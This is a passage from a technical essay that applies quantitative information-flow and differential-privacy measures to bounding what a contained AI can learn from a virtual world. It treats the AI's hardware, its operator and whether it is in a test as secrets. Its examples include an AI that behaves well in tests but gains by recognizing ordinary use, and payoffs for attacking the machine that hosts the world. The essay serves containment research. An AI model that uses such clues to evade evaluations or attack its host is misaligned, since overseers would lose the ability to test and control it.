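Min-entropy leakage assumes the best possible guess but averages over what the observer might see, so it is not fully a worst-case measure, though lecturers sometimes present it as one (e.g. Bultan 2021, *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*). For the one-in-a-million fault that displays the operator's name, the min-entropy leakage is about four millionths of a bit, so the rare complete leak affects this measure almost as little as it affects Shannon leakage. A measure based on the single most revealing observation would give rare leaks too much weight. As Smith notes, a password checker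 would then score as badly as a program that prints the password, because an attacker might happen to type the right one.

### The expected number of guesses

An AI might also be able to keep guessing until it succeeds. *Guessing entropy* is the average number of guesses it needs if it starts with the most likely value and works down the list:

G(X) = Σ i · pᵢ

Here p₁ is the largest probability, p₂ the next largest, and so on. With sixteen equally likely pairs of hardware and operator, the AI needs 8.5 guesses on average. After a clock reading it needs

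0.175 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 0.025 × (5 + 6 + … + 16) = 4.9 guesses

Boreale and Pampaloni's general result shows that an observation cannot increase this average number of guesses, because an observer who gains nothing from the observation can keep guessing in the original order. *Formal approaches to information hiding* incorrectly states that an increase is possible.

Shannon entropy gives a better guarantee about the average number of guesses than about a single guess. James Massey proved in 1994 that if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the average number of guesses is at least 2^(H−2) + 1. A clock reading leaves 3.36 bits, so the average must be at least 3.6 guesses, and the true average is 4.9. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) raises the lower bound by a factor that approaches 4/e, or about 1.47, when the entropy is large.

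The risk of a correct guess can be serious even when the average number of guesses needed is high. With the 64-bit secret, an observer of the all-or-nothing program needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses on average, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for the last-bits program. By this measure the last-bits program looks about 400 times worse, although only the all-or-nothing program often reveals the secret at once.

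Reversals like this also occur with very small secrets. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (Malacaria, 2011) calculates several measures for a secret with four equally likely values and a program that reveals only whether the secret has one particular value. In a virtual world, the program could be a lamp that lights up only on hardware A. The table compares the lamp with the clock when the hardware type is the only secret.

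| What the world reveals | Shannon leakage | Chance that the first guess is right | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| The lamp | 0.81 bits | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| One clock reading | 0.64 bits | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| The hardware type | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

The lamp leaks more than the clock by the Shannon measure, but an AI that reads the clock is more likely to guess right the first time and needs fewer guesses on average. The lamp identifies the type a quarter of the time and otherwise rules out only one type, while the clock always makes one type much more likely than the others but never certain. An AI with exactly three guesses would do better with the lamp. The lamp never leaves more than three candidates, so three guesses always succeed, whereas three guesses after a clock reading succeed only 90% of the time.

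### The case for Shannon leakage

Shannon leakage is much easier to add up. If a secret has two parts, its total leakage is the leakage about one part plus the leakage about the other part to someone who already knows the first:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

This is the *chain rule*. Suppose the four hardware types come from two manufacturers, each with an old and a new model, and the lamp lights up only for one manufacturer's old model. The lamp leaks 0.31 bits about the manufacturer and, to someone who knows the manufacturer, 0.5 bits about the model. The sum is the 0.81 bits in the table. With min-entropy leakage, each part is 0.58 bits and the sum is 1.17, although the lamp leaks only 1 bit about the hardware type by that measure. Builders who divide a long list of secrets among several teams can therefore combine the results reliably only with Shannon leakage. According to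 *Formal approaches to information hiding*, Shannon entropy is the only continuous measure that satisfies the chain rule, doesn't depend on the order of the values, and gives a fair coin 1 bit.

Shannon leakage is also symmetric, so an observation contains as much information about the secret as the secret does about the observation. Malacaria uses this to show that if a program is deterministic and its output depends only on the secret, its leakage equals the entropy of its output. Smith's two programs are of this kind. If a virtual world is too, its builders can calculate the leakage from how often each observation occurs, without working out what an AI would infer from it. Min-entropy leakage has no such shortcut in general.

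A Shannon leakage of zero is also a stronger assurance than a min-entropy leakage of zero, because it means the observation is independent of the secret under the chosen prior. Min-entropy leakage is zero whenever the observation fails to improve the best guess, even if it changes the observer's beliefs considerably. An AI might be 90% sure that it is in a test when it reads the clock from the earlier example, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. A reading of A or B raises its confidence to 97%, while C or D lowers it to 69%. Its best guess is still that it is in a test, which is right 90% of the time overall, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The Shannon leakage is 0.10 bits. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) criticizes min-entropy leakage more generally for largely disregarding what an observation reveals about the less likely values.

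The difference could matter in practice. If the AI misbehaves only when it is less than 75% sure that it is in a test, the clock reading determines how it behaves. Small changes in confidence can also accumulate. If the AI takes a second reading with an independent error, two readings of C, or two of D, lead it to guess that it is in ordinary use. With two readings, the overall chance of a correct guess rises to 93.2%, so together they leak 0.05 bits by the min-entropy measure, although each leaks zero bits alone.

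Smith acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that min-entropy leakage can be the same for two kinds of question that reveal very different amounts when repeated. Suppose a machine has one of 1,024 equally likely serial numbers. One virtual world reveals whether the number is exactly 500, and another reveals whether it is at most 512. Both double the chance of a correct guess, so each has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But the AI can find the serial number with ten well-chosen "at most" questions, while ten "exactly" questions raise its chance of guessing correctly to only 11 in 1,024. The Shannon leakage differs after a single question, at 1 bit for "at most 512" and 0.011 bits for "exactly 500".

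Average uncertainty is also more informative when an AI observes many separate facts. Imagine a virtual world with a thousand clocks, each driven by a different machine whose type is independent of the others. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of hardware types. After one reading from each clock, 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain per machine, and nearly all of the probability lies on about 2¹³⁵⁷ combinations. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (Christiansen and Duffy, 2012) proves a corresponding result for passwords. As the length grows, the average logarithm of the number of guesses, divided by the length, approaches the Shannon entropy per character. The chance of guessing all thousand machines correctly is 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁵¹⁵, which is too small to matter and is a poor guide to how much the AI has learned about the machines as a group.

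Malacaria defends Shannon leakage against Smith's two-program example by arguing that the comparison depends on a uniform prior, which has nothing to do with the programs. If the secret is never divisible by 8, the all-or-nothing program reveals nothing, and a program that copies the last few bits is clearly more dangerous. He also proves that Shannon leakage, the chance of a correct guess and the expected number of guesses rank deterministic programs the same way when the ranking must hold for every prior. One deterministic program leaks at least as much as another in this sense exactly when its output distinguishes every pair of secrets that the other program's output does.

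This shows that the ranking of Smith's programs depends on the prior, but his objection still stands for builders who have settled on a prior. If they consider all serial numbers equally likely, the AI has a one in eight chance of learning the number from the all-or-nothing program, and the Shannon figure doesn't show this risk.

### Matching the measure to the threat

The choice of measure depends on what the AI could do with the secret. If one correct guess at a serial number would let it attack the machine, the builders need to know the chance of a correct guess. Smith notes that *m* guesses succeed with at most *m* times the probability of one, so a limit on one guess also limits several. In the running example, four guesses at the hardware and operator succeed with probability 4 × 0.175 = 0.7. If the builders are more concerned about the AI gradually piecing together a picture of the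 outside from thousands of small facts, Shannon leakage is the more natural choice.

Two programs can pose different risks even when they give an observer almost the same chance of a correct guess. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits. Both give the observer about a one in eight chance of guessing the secret, and their min-entropy leakage is almost identical. An AI that can make eight attempts is certain to succeed against the program that hides three bits, but its chance against the all-or-nothing program hardly improves. If one wrong attempt would set off a tripwire, though, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the AI can tell from the output whether it has the full serial number and can wait to act until it does.

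## Bounds that hold for any prior and any goal

Builders can calculate the most that a virtual world could reveal to any observer, even if they don't know what an AI believes when it enters or what it would do with anything it learned there, because this maximum depends only on the channel. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, recommend such limits because priors are often unknown and a harmless fact may become useful later. Their example is a person's favorite dish, which could become sensitive if medical researchers link it to a disease.

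### Capacity

The *capacity* of a channel is its largest leakage over all priors. *Shannon capacity* is the largest Shannon leakage. *Bayes capacity* is the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Its base-2 logarithm, *min-capacity*, is the largest min-entropy leakage.

To find the Bayes capacity, one takes the largest entry in each column of the channel table and adds up these column maxima:

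Bayes capacity = Σ M(y), where M(y) = max p(y | x)

The maximum is over all values of the secret, and the sum is over all observations. Let p be the prior probability of the most likely secret. The probability that the observer sees *y* and correctly guesses *x* is p(x) · p(y | x), which is at most p · M(y). Summed over all observations, the observer's chance of success is at most p times the Bayes capacity. If all secrets are equally likely, the observer reaches this limit. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009) studied this maximum over priors in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, soon after Smith proposed min-entropy leakage.

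In the running example, each of the four columns has a maximum of 0.7, so the Bayes capacity of one clock reading is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, or 1.49 bits. This equals the min-entropy leakage for an AI that considers all sixteen pairs of hardware and operator equally likely, and no other prior gives a higher figure.

Shannon capacity has no such simple formula in general. But the clock's readings are symmetric across the four hardware types, so equal probabilities again give the maximum, 0.64 bits.

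Shannon capacity is never larger than min-capacity, and it can be much smaller. It measures how much information a sender can transmit reliably. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, argue that it can therefore understate a leak, because an observer can benefit from a better guess even if the guess is unreliable. Suppose that 51% of the time, a clue in a virtual world correctly indicates whether an AI is being tested. If the AI would otherwise have a 50% chance of guessing correctly, the clue improves that chance by a factor of 1.02, so the min-capacity is 0.029 bits. The Shannon capacity is about 0.0003 bits, roughly a hundred times less.

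Min-capacity is zero only under noninterference. Min-entropy leakage can be zero in other cases too, as it was for the AI that was already 90% sure it was in a test when it read a clock that is right 80% of the time. With test status as the secret, the clock's column maxima are 0.4 each, so its Bayes capacity is 1.6 and its min-capacity is 0.68 bits.

### Counting the possible observations

In a deterministic channel, each secret always produces the same observation, so every entry in the table is 0 or 1. Each observation that can occur has a column maximum of 1, so the Bayes capacity is the number of distinct observations. A world that can present *n* observations therefore leaks at most log₂ *n* bits. This *counting bound* also holds for noisy channels, because no column maximum can exceed 1. Bayes capacity also cannot exceed the number of possible secrets, because each row adds up to 1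 and the column maxima cannot add up to more than the whole table.

Counting outputs ranks Smith's two programs in the opposite order from Shannon leakage. For a 64-bit secret, the all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs, and the last-bits program has 2⁹. For deterministic channels, Shannon capacity and min-capacity both equal the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so the capacities are about 61 bits and 9 bits. An observer with good reason to expect a multiple of 8 would learn much more from the all-or-nothing program than one with a uniform prior, and capacity covers both observers because it is the maximum leakage over all priors.

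Builders can apply the counting bound by limiting what the AI can see. If they round a clock to four possible readings, one reading leaks at most 2 bits, whatever the hardware does. Adding noise does not by itself guarantee a bound. Issa and colleagues show that if a secret can be any real number, adding continuous noise to it leaves the min-capacity infinite, however large the noise, because two secrets that are far enough apart still produce clearly different observations.

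They also compare the two approaches for keystrokes sent over a network, whose timing can help an eavesdropper work out a password. In one scheme, the computer holds each keystroke for a random time before sending it. In the other, it sends keystrokes in batches at fixed intervals, with a maximum number per batch. With the same average delay, batching leaks a quarter less and almost never has to drop a keystroke. The designer can make batching's leakage rate as low as they like by lengthening the intervals, but this increases the delay.

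### Gain functions

An AI might only need to know part of the secret, or to choose an action that works well enough under several possibilities. A *gain function* describes the AI's goal as a table with a row for each action *w* and a column for each secret *x*. The entry g(w, x) is what the AI gains by taking action *w* when the secret is *x*. If the actions are guesses, with a gain of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, the expected gain is the chance of guessing correctly.

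For example, an AI might want to attack the machine that runs its world. It can either prepare an attack that is worth 10 on one type of hardware and nothing on the others, or use a general attack that is worth 4 on any type.

| Action | Hardware A | Hardware B | Hardware C | Hardware D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack for A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack for B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack for C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
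| Attack for D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| General attack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the four types are equally likely, attacking one type has an expected gain of 2.5, so the AI does better with the general attack, which has an expected gain of 4. After a clock reading, it attacks the indicated type, and its expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The reading therefore multiplies its expected gain by 1.75. Without the general attack, the expected gain would rise from 2.5 to 7, a factor of 2.8.

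### The miracle theorem

The observation multiplies the expected gain by less than the Bayes capacity in the first case and by exactly that factor in the second. Alvim and several of the same co-authors proved that, for any prior and any gain function without negative entries, an observation multiplies the observer's expected gain by at most the Bayes capacity. They call this result the *miracle theorem*.

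The proof takes two lines. Let G be the expected gain of the best action before the observation, which is the largest value of Σ p(x) g(w, x) over all actions *w*. Let G′ be the expected gain when the observer chooses the best action for each observation. Then

for each y: max Σ p(x) p(y | x) g(w, x) ≤ M(y) · max Σ p(x) g(w, x) = M(y) · G

adding up over all y: G′ ≤ Σ M(y) · G = Bayes capacity × G

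In the first line, the maxima are over the actions and the sums are over the secrets. The inequality replaces each p(y | x) with the column maximum M(y), which is at least as large. If every gain is zero or more, this cannot decrease the sum, but multiplying a negative gain by a larger number can. The theorem therefore does not cover goals with penalties for wrong actions, and for those goals a count of bits can be a very poor guide.

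The theorem cannot be improved for observers in general. Alvim and colleagues show that for any prior that rules out none of the secrets, some goal makes the expected gain rise by the full Bayes capacity. They construct it by making each correct guess worth more the less likely it is. Take the AI that is 90% sure it is in a test, and suppose that recognizing ordinary use is worth 9 to it and recognizing a test is worth 1. Before the clock reading, either guess has an expected gain of 0.9. Afterwards it follows the clock, and its expected gain is

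0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.44

This is 1.6 times as much as before, although the reading did not improve its chance of guessing correctly. An AI that behaves well in tests but would gain a great deal by recognizing ordinary use might have a goal of this kind.

The phrase "any prior" also needs care, because an AI's beliefs may be wrong. An AI that started with a bad guess can improve on its own earlier performance by a factor larger than the Bayes capacity. Its performance still can't exceed the Bayes capacity times what a well-informed observer could have expected without the observation, because the AI can't use the observation better than that observer could.

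As Issa and colleagues point out, the chance of a correct guess after an observation is at most the chance before it multiplied by a factor set by the channel, and the designer controls only that factor. If the AI already has a 40% chance of guessing the hardware, a factor of 2.8 allows it to reach certainty.

Capacity, like min-entropy leakage, measures only a relative increase. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that reveals the 10-bit password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000. The chance of guessing all the passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing the password of a user the guesser picks rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, so both increases count as 10 bits.

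Builders may therefore want a limit on the difference as well. For a known channel table, deciding whether some prior raises the chance of a correct guess by at least a given amount is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But Issa and colleagues prove a simple upper limit of 1 minus the reciprocal of the Bayes capacity. One clock reading can't raise the chance that any guess is correct by more than 1 − 1/2.8, or about 64 percentage points. A world with a min-capacity of 0.01 bits can't raise it by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

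### Facts outside the secret

Collateral leakage can extend to facts the builders never thought of. For example, if some types of hardware are more common in some countries, a clock reading also gives the AI information about which country it is in. The builders may not know how strong this connection is.

*Maximal leakage*, which Issa and colleagues introduced, covers such facts. It applies to every fact U that is linked to the observation only through the secret, including facts that depend on the secret partly by chance. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can raise the chance of guessing such a fact correctly.

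The maximum over all possible facts is again the min-capacity, as long as the prior rules out none of the secrets. It can't be higher because of the miracle theorem. We can treat guessing a particular country as an action whose gain is the probability of that country given the hardware, and the theorem applies because probabilities are never negative. If the AI's best guess about the country has a 5% chance of being right, one clock reading can raise that chance to at most 14%, however closely hardware and country are related.

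To show that some fact reaches the limit, Issa and colleagues split the likelier secrets into equally likely pieces. If the AI is 90% sure it is in a test, tests could be divided into nine kinds with a probability of 10% each, the same as ordinary use. The AI's chance of guessing which of the ten possibilities is true rises from 10% before the clock reading to 16% afterwards. This is the full factor of 1.6, even though the reading doesn't help the AI tell one kind of test from another.

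Alvim and colleagues prove a similar result for secrets that seem unrelated to a channel. In an example they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, someone who knows only that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Nobody can list every such connection in advance, but the channel's capacity limits how much it can reveal through any of them.

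Maximal leakage stays the same if the AI chooses which fact to guess after seeing the observation, makes several guesses, or counts a near miss as a success. The first case is especially relevant to a virtual world, where an AI might notice something odd and only then ask what it implies. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends the limit to observers whose gain is any non-negative function of the probability they gave to the right answer.

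Maximal leakage averages over observations. Bielova's *Dynamic Leakage* identifies this as a general limitation of measures that evaluate a program as a whole. For the fault that displays the operator's name in one run out of a million, the Bayes capacity is only 1.000003, although the AI in the affected run learns the name. Limiting what every individual observation reveals requires the stricter guarantee that differential privacy expresses with epsilon. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding capacity as e^ε.

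The other gap concerns what the AI already knows. Suppose the builders number the hardware types from 0 to 3, add a random key from 0 to 3, and display the remainder after dividing by 4. Every remainder is equally likely for every type, so the display alone leaks nothing. But an AI that remembers the key from training can subtract it and learn the hardware type for certain, a gain of 2 bits. Issa and colleagues prove that prior knowledge can't increase the maximal leakage if that knowledge is related to the observation only through the secret, which here is the hardware type. The key doesn't meet this condition because the builders used it to compute the display.

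### A world's size and its dependence on the outside

A virtual world can be enormous and still reveal little about the outside. Suppose the builders prepare two versions of a world containing 10 million bits of terrain, text and rules. They use one version for tests and the other for ordinary use, and nothing else about the world depends on the outside. The AI sees one of only two possible worlds, so the Bayes capacity is at most 2, and the world leaks at most 1 bit. Seeing the world at most doubles the AI's chance of correctly guessing the test status, the hardware and the operator together.

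The same limit applies if the builders generate the terrain at random, even though there are then too many possible worlds for the counting bound to help. The outside affects the world only through the builders' choice between two versions, which carries at most 1 bit. By the *data-processing inequality*, nothing the builders do with that choice afterwards can add information about the outside, so the finished world can't leak more than 1 bit.

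A tiny world can leak everything it contains. For example, a world consisting only of four lamps, each on or off, contains 4 bits. It can leak all 4, which is enough to distinguish all sixteen pairs of hardware and operator.

How much a virtual world leaks depends on how it would have differed if the outside had been different. An encyclopedia leaks nothing about the hardware if the builders would have included the same edition on any machine, but it leaks a great deal about physics, because a different universe would have produced a different encyclopedia. If every outside on the builders' list has the same physics, however, the calculated leakage excludes everything the physics chapters reveal.

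A proof of low leakage must therefore cover every choice the builders made while knowing about the outside, not just the details they recognized as clues. Even someone who picks a "random" number may favor numbers common in their culture. The builders' intentions don't matter, because an AI can use a regularity even if nobody put it there deliberately.

Builders can sometimes avoid the problem by making their choices before they know the secret. If they finish and seal the world, then toss a coin to decide whether the run will be a test, the contents of the world can't depend on the result. They still have to check for differences that arise after the toss, such as how long the computer takes or how often somebody intervenes. This method doesn't work for physics or human nature, because every human builder already knows something about them.

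### The difficulty of certifying heavy containment

Capacity seems well suited to the guarantee Babcock and colleagues require for heavy containment, which concerns a full description of the virtual world. If the min-capacity of that description were close to zero, then by the data-processing inequality nothing an AI deduced from it could leak more than that. The builders would not need to know the AI's beliefs or list the facts it might infer.

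To calculate the capacity, the virtual world's builders need a row of the channel table for each possible outside. They know what they built in the actual outside, but for the others they need to know what they would have built if they had been another organization, used other machines or lived under other laws of physics. A mathematical proof about the world's code can't settle this, because the answer depends on what people would have chosen to build.

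The builders can assume that everything they wrote might depend on the outside, but the resulting bound is usually too high to be useful. For one kilobyte of code or settings, the counting bound is 8,000 bits, which is enough to identify one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible outsides. In the running example, the hardware, the operator and the test status together amount to only 5 bits, so this bound rules out nothing. To get a useful guarantee from counting alone, builders would have to reduce the part of the world that might depend on the outside to a few bits, then produce everything else by a process that does not depend on the outside.

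The proof must also cover the AI's own code, which heavy containment places inside the world. A short learning algorithm that starts with no data might contain a few kilobytes of human choices, whereas a large language model contains billions of numbers learned from human text. The counting bound is useless for such a model, and the actual leakage about the human world is obviously large.

Even if the builders knew exactly how the world depended on the outside, the calculation could be infeasible. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) studies how hard it is to decide whether a program leaks no more than a given number of bits. It considers very simple programs, with no loops and only true-or-false variables. Checking noninterference for these programs is coNP-complete, which is already hard in the worst case. Checking a limit on leakage is PP-hard under every definition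 the paper examines, including Shannon leakage, min-entropy leakage and channel capacity. Computer scientists believe that PP-hard problems are harder still, and a typical one is deciding whether most of a program's possible inputs produce a particular result.

The counting bound helps explain why a numerical limit is harder to check than noninterference. Two secrets that produce different outputs are enough to show that a deterministic program violates noninterference, but showing that its capacity exceeds 20 bits requires finding more than a million different outputs. These hardness results concern the worst case, but builders can design a world to be easy to analyze, for example by letting the outside affect it only through a single, narrow interface.

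In practice, information tends to reach the AI from outside by many routes, and the routes can affect one another. The operator may choose both the hardware and the language on the signs, while the hardware affects both the clock and the graphics. In *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, Makur and Singh (2025) study leakage through networks of this kind, which they describe as still far from fully understood. Their method removes one variable at a time, multiplies the capacities of the separate steps, and subtracts a correction for overlap. Unlike many earlier results, it covers secrets with more than two values, but it works only for channels where the second-largest entries in the columns add up to at most 1. For the clock, they add up to 0.4.

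Testing can't easily replace a proof. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible observations, and also grows as the rarest secret becomes less likely. A world with twenty independent yes-or-no details has about a million possible observations. With sixteen equally likely secrets, estimating the leakage accurately without assuming anything else about the channel would take on the order of a million samples, and each additional detail would nearly double that number.

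## Guarantees modelled on differential privacy

Capacity averages over everything the AI might see. Differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed for databases, instead limits how much any one observation can reveal. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit, which holds whatever the AI believed beforehand.

### One person in a database

Statistics about a group can reveal information about individual members. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of average salaries. Suppose someone learns the average salary of a group of 100 people, and later the average after one person has left. They can multiply each average by the number of people it covers, then subtract the second total from the first to get the exact salary of the person who left.

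The statistician Tore Dalenius once proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard, and proposed differential privacy instead. Two databases are *neighbours* if they differ in one person's record. A randomized method of answering questions satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any neighbours D and D′ and any set S of possible answers,

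Pr[the answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the answer from D′ is in S]

With an epsilon of 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The usual method adds random noise to the true answer. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes the standard version, which draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve. The average size of the noise is s/ε, where s is the most that one record can change the true answer.

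### The local form and the clock

In this setting, somebody trustworthy holds the whole database and adds the noise. In *local differential privacy*, people randomize their own data before they send it, so they don't have to trust the collector. Google, Apple and Microsoft have used it to gather statistics from browsers and operating systems. The guarantee then covers any two values x and x′ that a person's data might have:

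p(y | x) ≤ e^ε · p(y | x′) for every observation y

This is a condition on the channel table, so it applies directly to a virtual world. In each column, the largest entry can be at most e^ε times the smallest. In the running example, each of the clock's columns has one entry of 0.7, and the rest are 0.1. The largest ratio is therefore 7, so ε is ln 7, or 1.95. In bits, the same ratio is log₂ 7, or 2.81.

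For the same clock, min-entropy leakage compares the entry 0.7 with 0.25, the overall probability of each reading, and gives log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.49 bits. Shannon leakage is lower, at 0.64 bits, because it averages this figure with the −1.32 bits from the 30% of readings that are wrong. Epsilon is higher, at 2.81, because it compares 0.7 with the smallest entry in the column instead of the column's average of 0.25.

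Epsilon also limits how far an observation can change the AI's confidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two secrets by the ratio of their entries in the observed column, so one observation can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^ε. If the secret is whether this is a test, the clock's entries are 0.4 and 0.1, and e^ε is 4. The AI that is 90% sure it is in a test can then move at most to 69% or 97%, the same shifts for which min-entropy leakage was zero. Epsilon is therefore more useful than min-entropy leakage if the builders fear what an AI would do once its confidence falls below some threshold.

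### Neighbouring outsides

The local form treats any two outsides as neighbours. This suits a short list of secrets, but it is very hard to satisfy when the outsides differ in hundreds of facts. The builders can instead follow the database version, which counts two outsides as neighbours only if they differ in one fact. The protection then weakens with each additional difference. If a sign revealed the operator as reliably as the clock reveals the hardware, outsides that differ in one of these facts could differ in probability by a factor of 7, and outsides that differ in both by a factor of 49. In general, outsides that differ in *d* facts can differ in probability by a factor of e^(dε).

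An epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing which databases count as neighbours. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) call two databases neighbours if one has an extra record. They prove that the guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε for two databases of equal size that differ in one record, because changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another. The practitioners interviewed for *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) mostly considered epsilon and the definition of neighbours together.

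The definition can also miss large disclosures. If the builders count two outsides as neighbours only when they differ in hardware or operator, no chain of neighbours connects outsides with different laws of physics. The virtual world could then contain an accurate textbook on the outside's physics without any change in epsilon.

A similar problem arises when a company trains a model on its own code and wants to keep trade secrets out of it. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to list its secrets, mark the files that contain each one, and say which changes to a file alter only the secret. The paper calls this perhaps the hardest part of using its definition. A secret can turn up in any file, whereas a user's data usually comes with an account name. The builders of a virtual world face a harder task still, because a fact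 about the outside can influence design choices that nobody has connected with it.

Ganesh and colleagues also let the level of protection vary by secret. For each secret, the company sets a limit on the chance that an attacker can reconstruct it, given how well the attacker could have guessed it beforehand. Builders could similarly allow more to leak about the processor type than about the tripwires.

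### From epsilon to the chance of a correct guess

The largest entry in a column is at most e^ε times any other entry in it, so the column maxima sum to at most e^ε. The Bayes capacity therefore cannot exceed e^ε. If the number of secrets is known, a tighter limit follows.

Let there be *k* secrets, and let M(y) be the largest entry in column *y*. Each of the other *k* − 1 entries in the column is at least M(y)/e^ε, so the column adds up to at least

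M(y) · (1 + (k − 1)/e^ε) = M(y) · (e^ε + k − 1)/e^ε

Each of the *k* rows adds up to 1, so the whole table adds up to *k*. Summing the line above over all columns gives

k ≥ Bayes capacity · (e^ε + k − 1)/e^ε

and therefore

Bayes capacity ≤ k · e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

For the clock and four types of hardware, this limit is 4 × 7/(7 + 3) = 2.8, which equals the clock's Bayes capacity. The clock reaches the limit because each column has one large entry and the others are as small as ε permits. Gonze and colleagues call this kind of channel *generalized randomized response*. It gives the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the wrong values at random.

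The limit can also be well above the clock's actual Bayes capacity. If the secret is the pair of hardware and operator, there are sixteen possibilities and the formula gives 16 × 7/22, or about 5.1. The capacity is still 2.8, because the operator has no effect on the clock. Builders who have the full channel table can calculate the capacity exactly by adding up the column maxima. The formula is useful only when all they have is a guaranteed epsilon.

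### A thousand protected facts

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, extend the limit to a database of *u* people, each of whom has one of *v* possible values. In a virtual world, these can be *u* facts about the outside. If neighbours differ in one fact, the min-entropy leakage about all the facts together is, for any prior, at most

u · log₂( v · e^ε / (e^ε + v − 1) )

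This is the previous limit in bits, counted once for each fact. With an epsilon of 0.1 and two-valued facts, it is log₂(2.210/2.105), or about 0.07 bits per fact, which adds up to about 70 bits for 1,000 facts.

Some channels do leak this much, such as one that reports each fact separately with a 52.5% chance of being correct. An AI that considers all combinations equally likely still has almost no chance of guessing the whole list, since its probability of success rises only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 2⁻⁹³⁰, but it may not care about the whole list.

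Suppose each fact is whether a particular object in the virtual world was modelled on something in country A or country B. All the builders come from the same country, so all 1,000 facts have the same value. The AI initially considers the two countries equally likely. On average, 525 of the 1,000 reports point to the right country. Each report is weak evidence on its own, but by going with the majority, the AI identifies the country correctly about 94% of the time.

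Every fact still has its guarantee of 0.1, but that guarantee compares outsides that differ in one fact. The AI is telling apart two outsides that differ in all 1,000, and the probability of the same set of reports can differ between them by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰. Differential privacy limits what an observer learns about a fact from that fact's own contribution, but not what the observer learns about it from the other facts. To hide the country, the builders would have to count outsides with different countries as neighbours and keep all 1,000 reports together within the chosen epsilon.

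This is a strength for statisticians because, as Alvim and colleagues point out, a database query would be useless if it revealed nothing about the group. But the builders of a virtual world often want to hide this kind of general information, such as the century or the existence of human beings.

A language model from Google shows the same pattern. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training a billion-parameter model under differential privacy from the start. Epsilon is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), with a tiny allowance for failure. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it continued with the original text. They found no memorized passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some. The model still learned English and something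 about the world. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without privacy.

The guarantee also treats copies of a passage as separate items. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and a passage that appears seven times has an epsilon of about 14 instead of 2. Anything that many documents mention has hardly any formal protection.

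### Low capacity and infinite epsilon

A small epsilon guarantees a small capacity, but a small capacity does not guarantee a small epsilon. For example, a virtual world might have a million equally likely operators and contain a lamp that is lit exactly when one particular laboratory is the operator. There are only two possible observations, so the world leaks at most 1 bit by any of the earlier measures, and its Shannon leakage is only about 0.00002 bits. But the probability that the lamp is lit is 1 if that laboratory is the operator and 0 otherwise, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and so is epsilon.

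An infinite epsilon can also come from a nearly harmless leak. Suppose the builders choose an organization at random from a list of 1,000, excluding their own, and put its name on a sign. An AI that reads the sign can rule out that one organization. The Bayes capacity is 1,000/999, or about 0.0014 bits, yet epsilon is infinite because the builders never display their own name. In their 2010 paper, Alvim and colleagues use a channel of this type to show that capacity can approach zero while epsilon grows without limit.

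Epsilon is infinite for both the lamp and the sign, although the lamp identifies one operator with certainty and the sign only rules one out. Builders who insist on a finite epsilon would have to remove both.

### Telling two worlds apart

A more tolerant version of the guarantee adds a second number, delta (δ). For any neighbours x and x′ and any set S of observations, it requires

Pr[S | x] ≤ e^ε · Pr[S | x′] + δ

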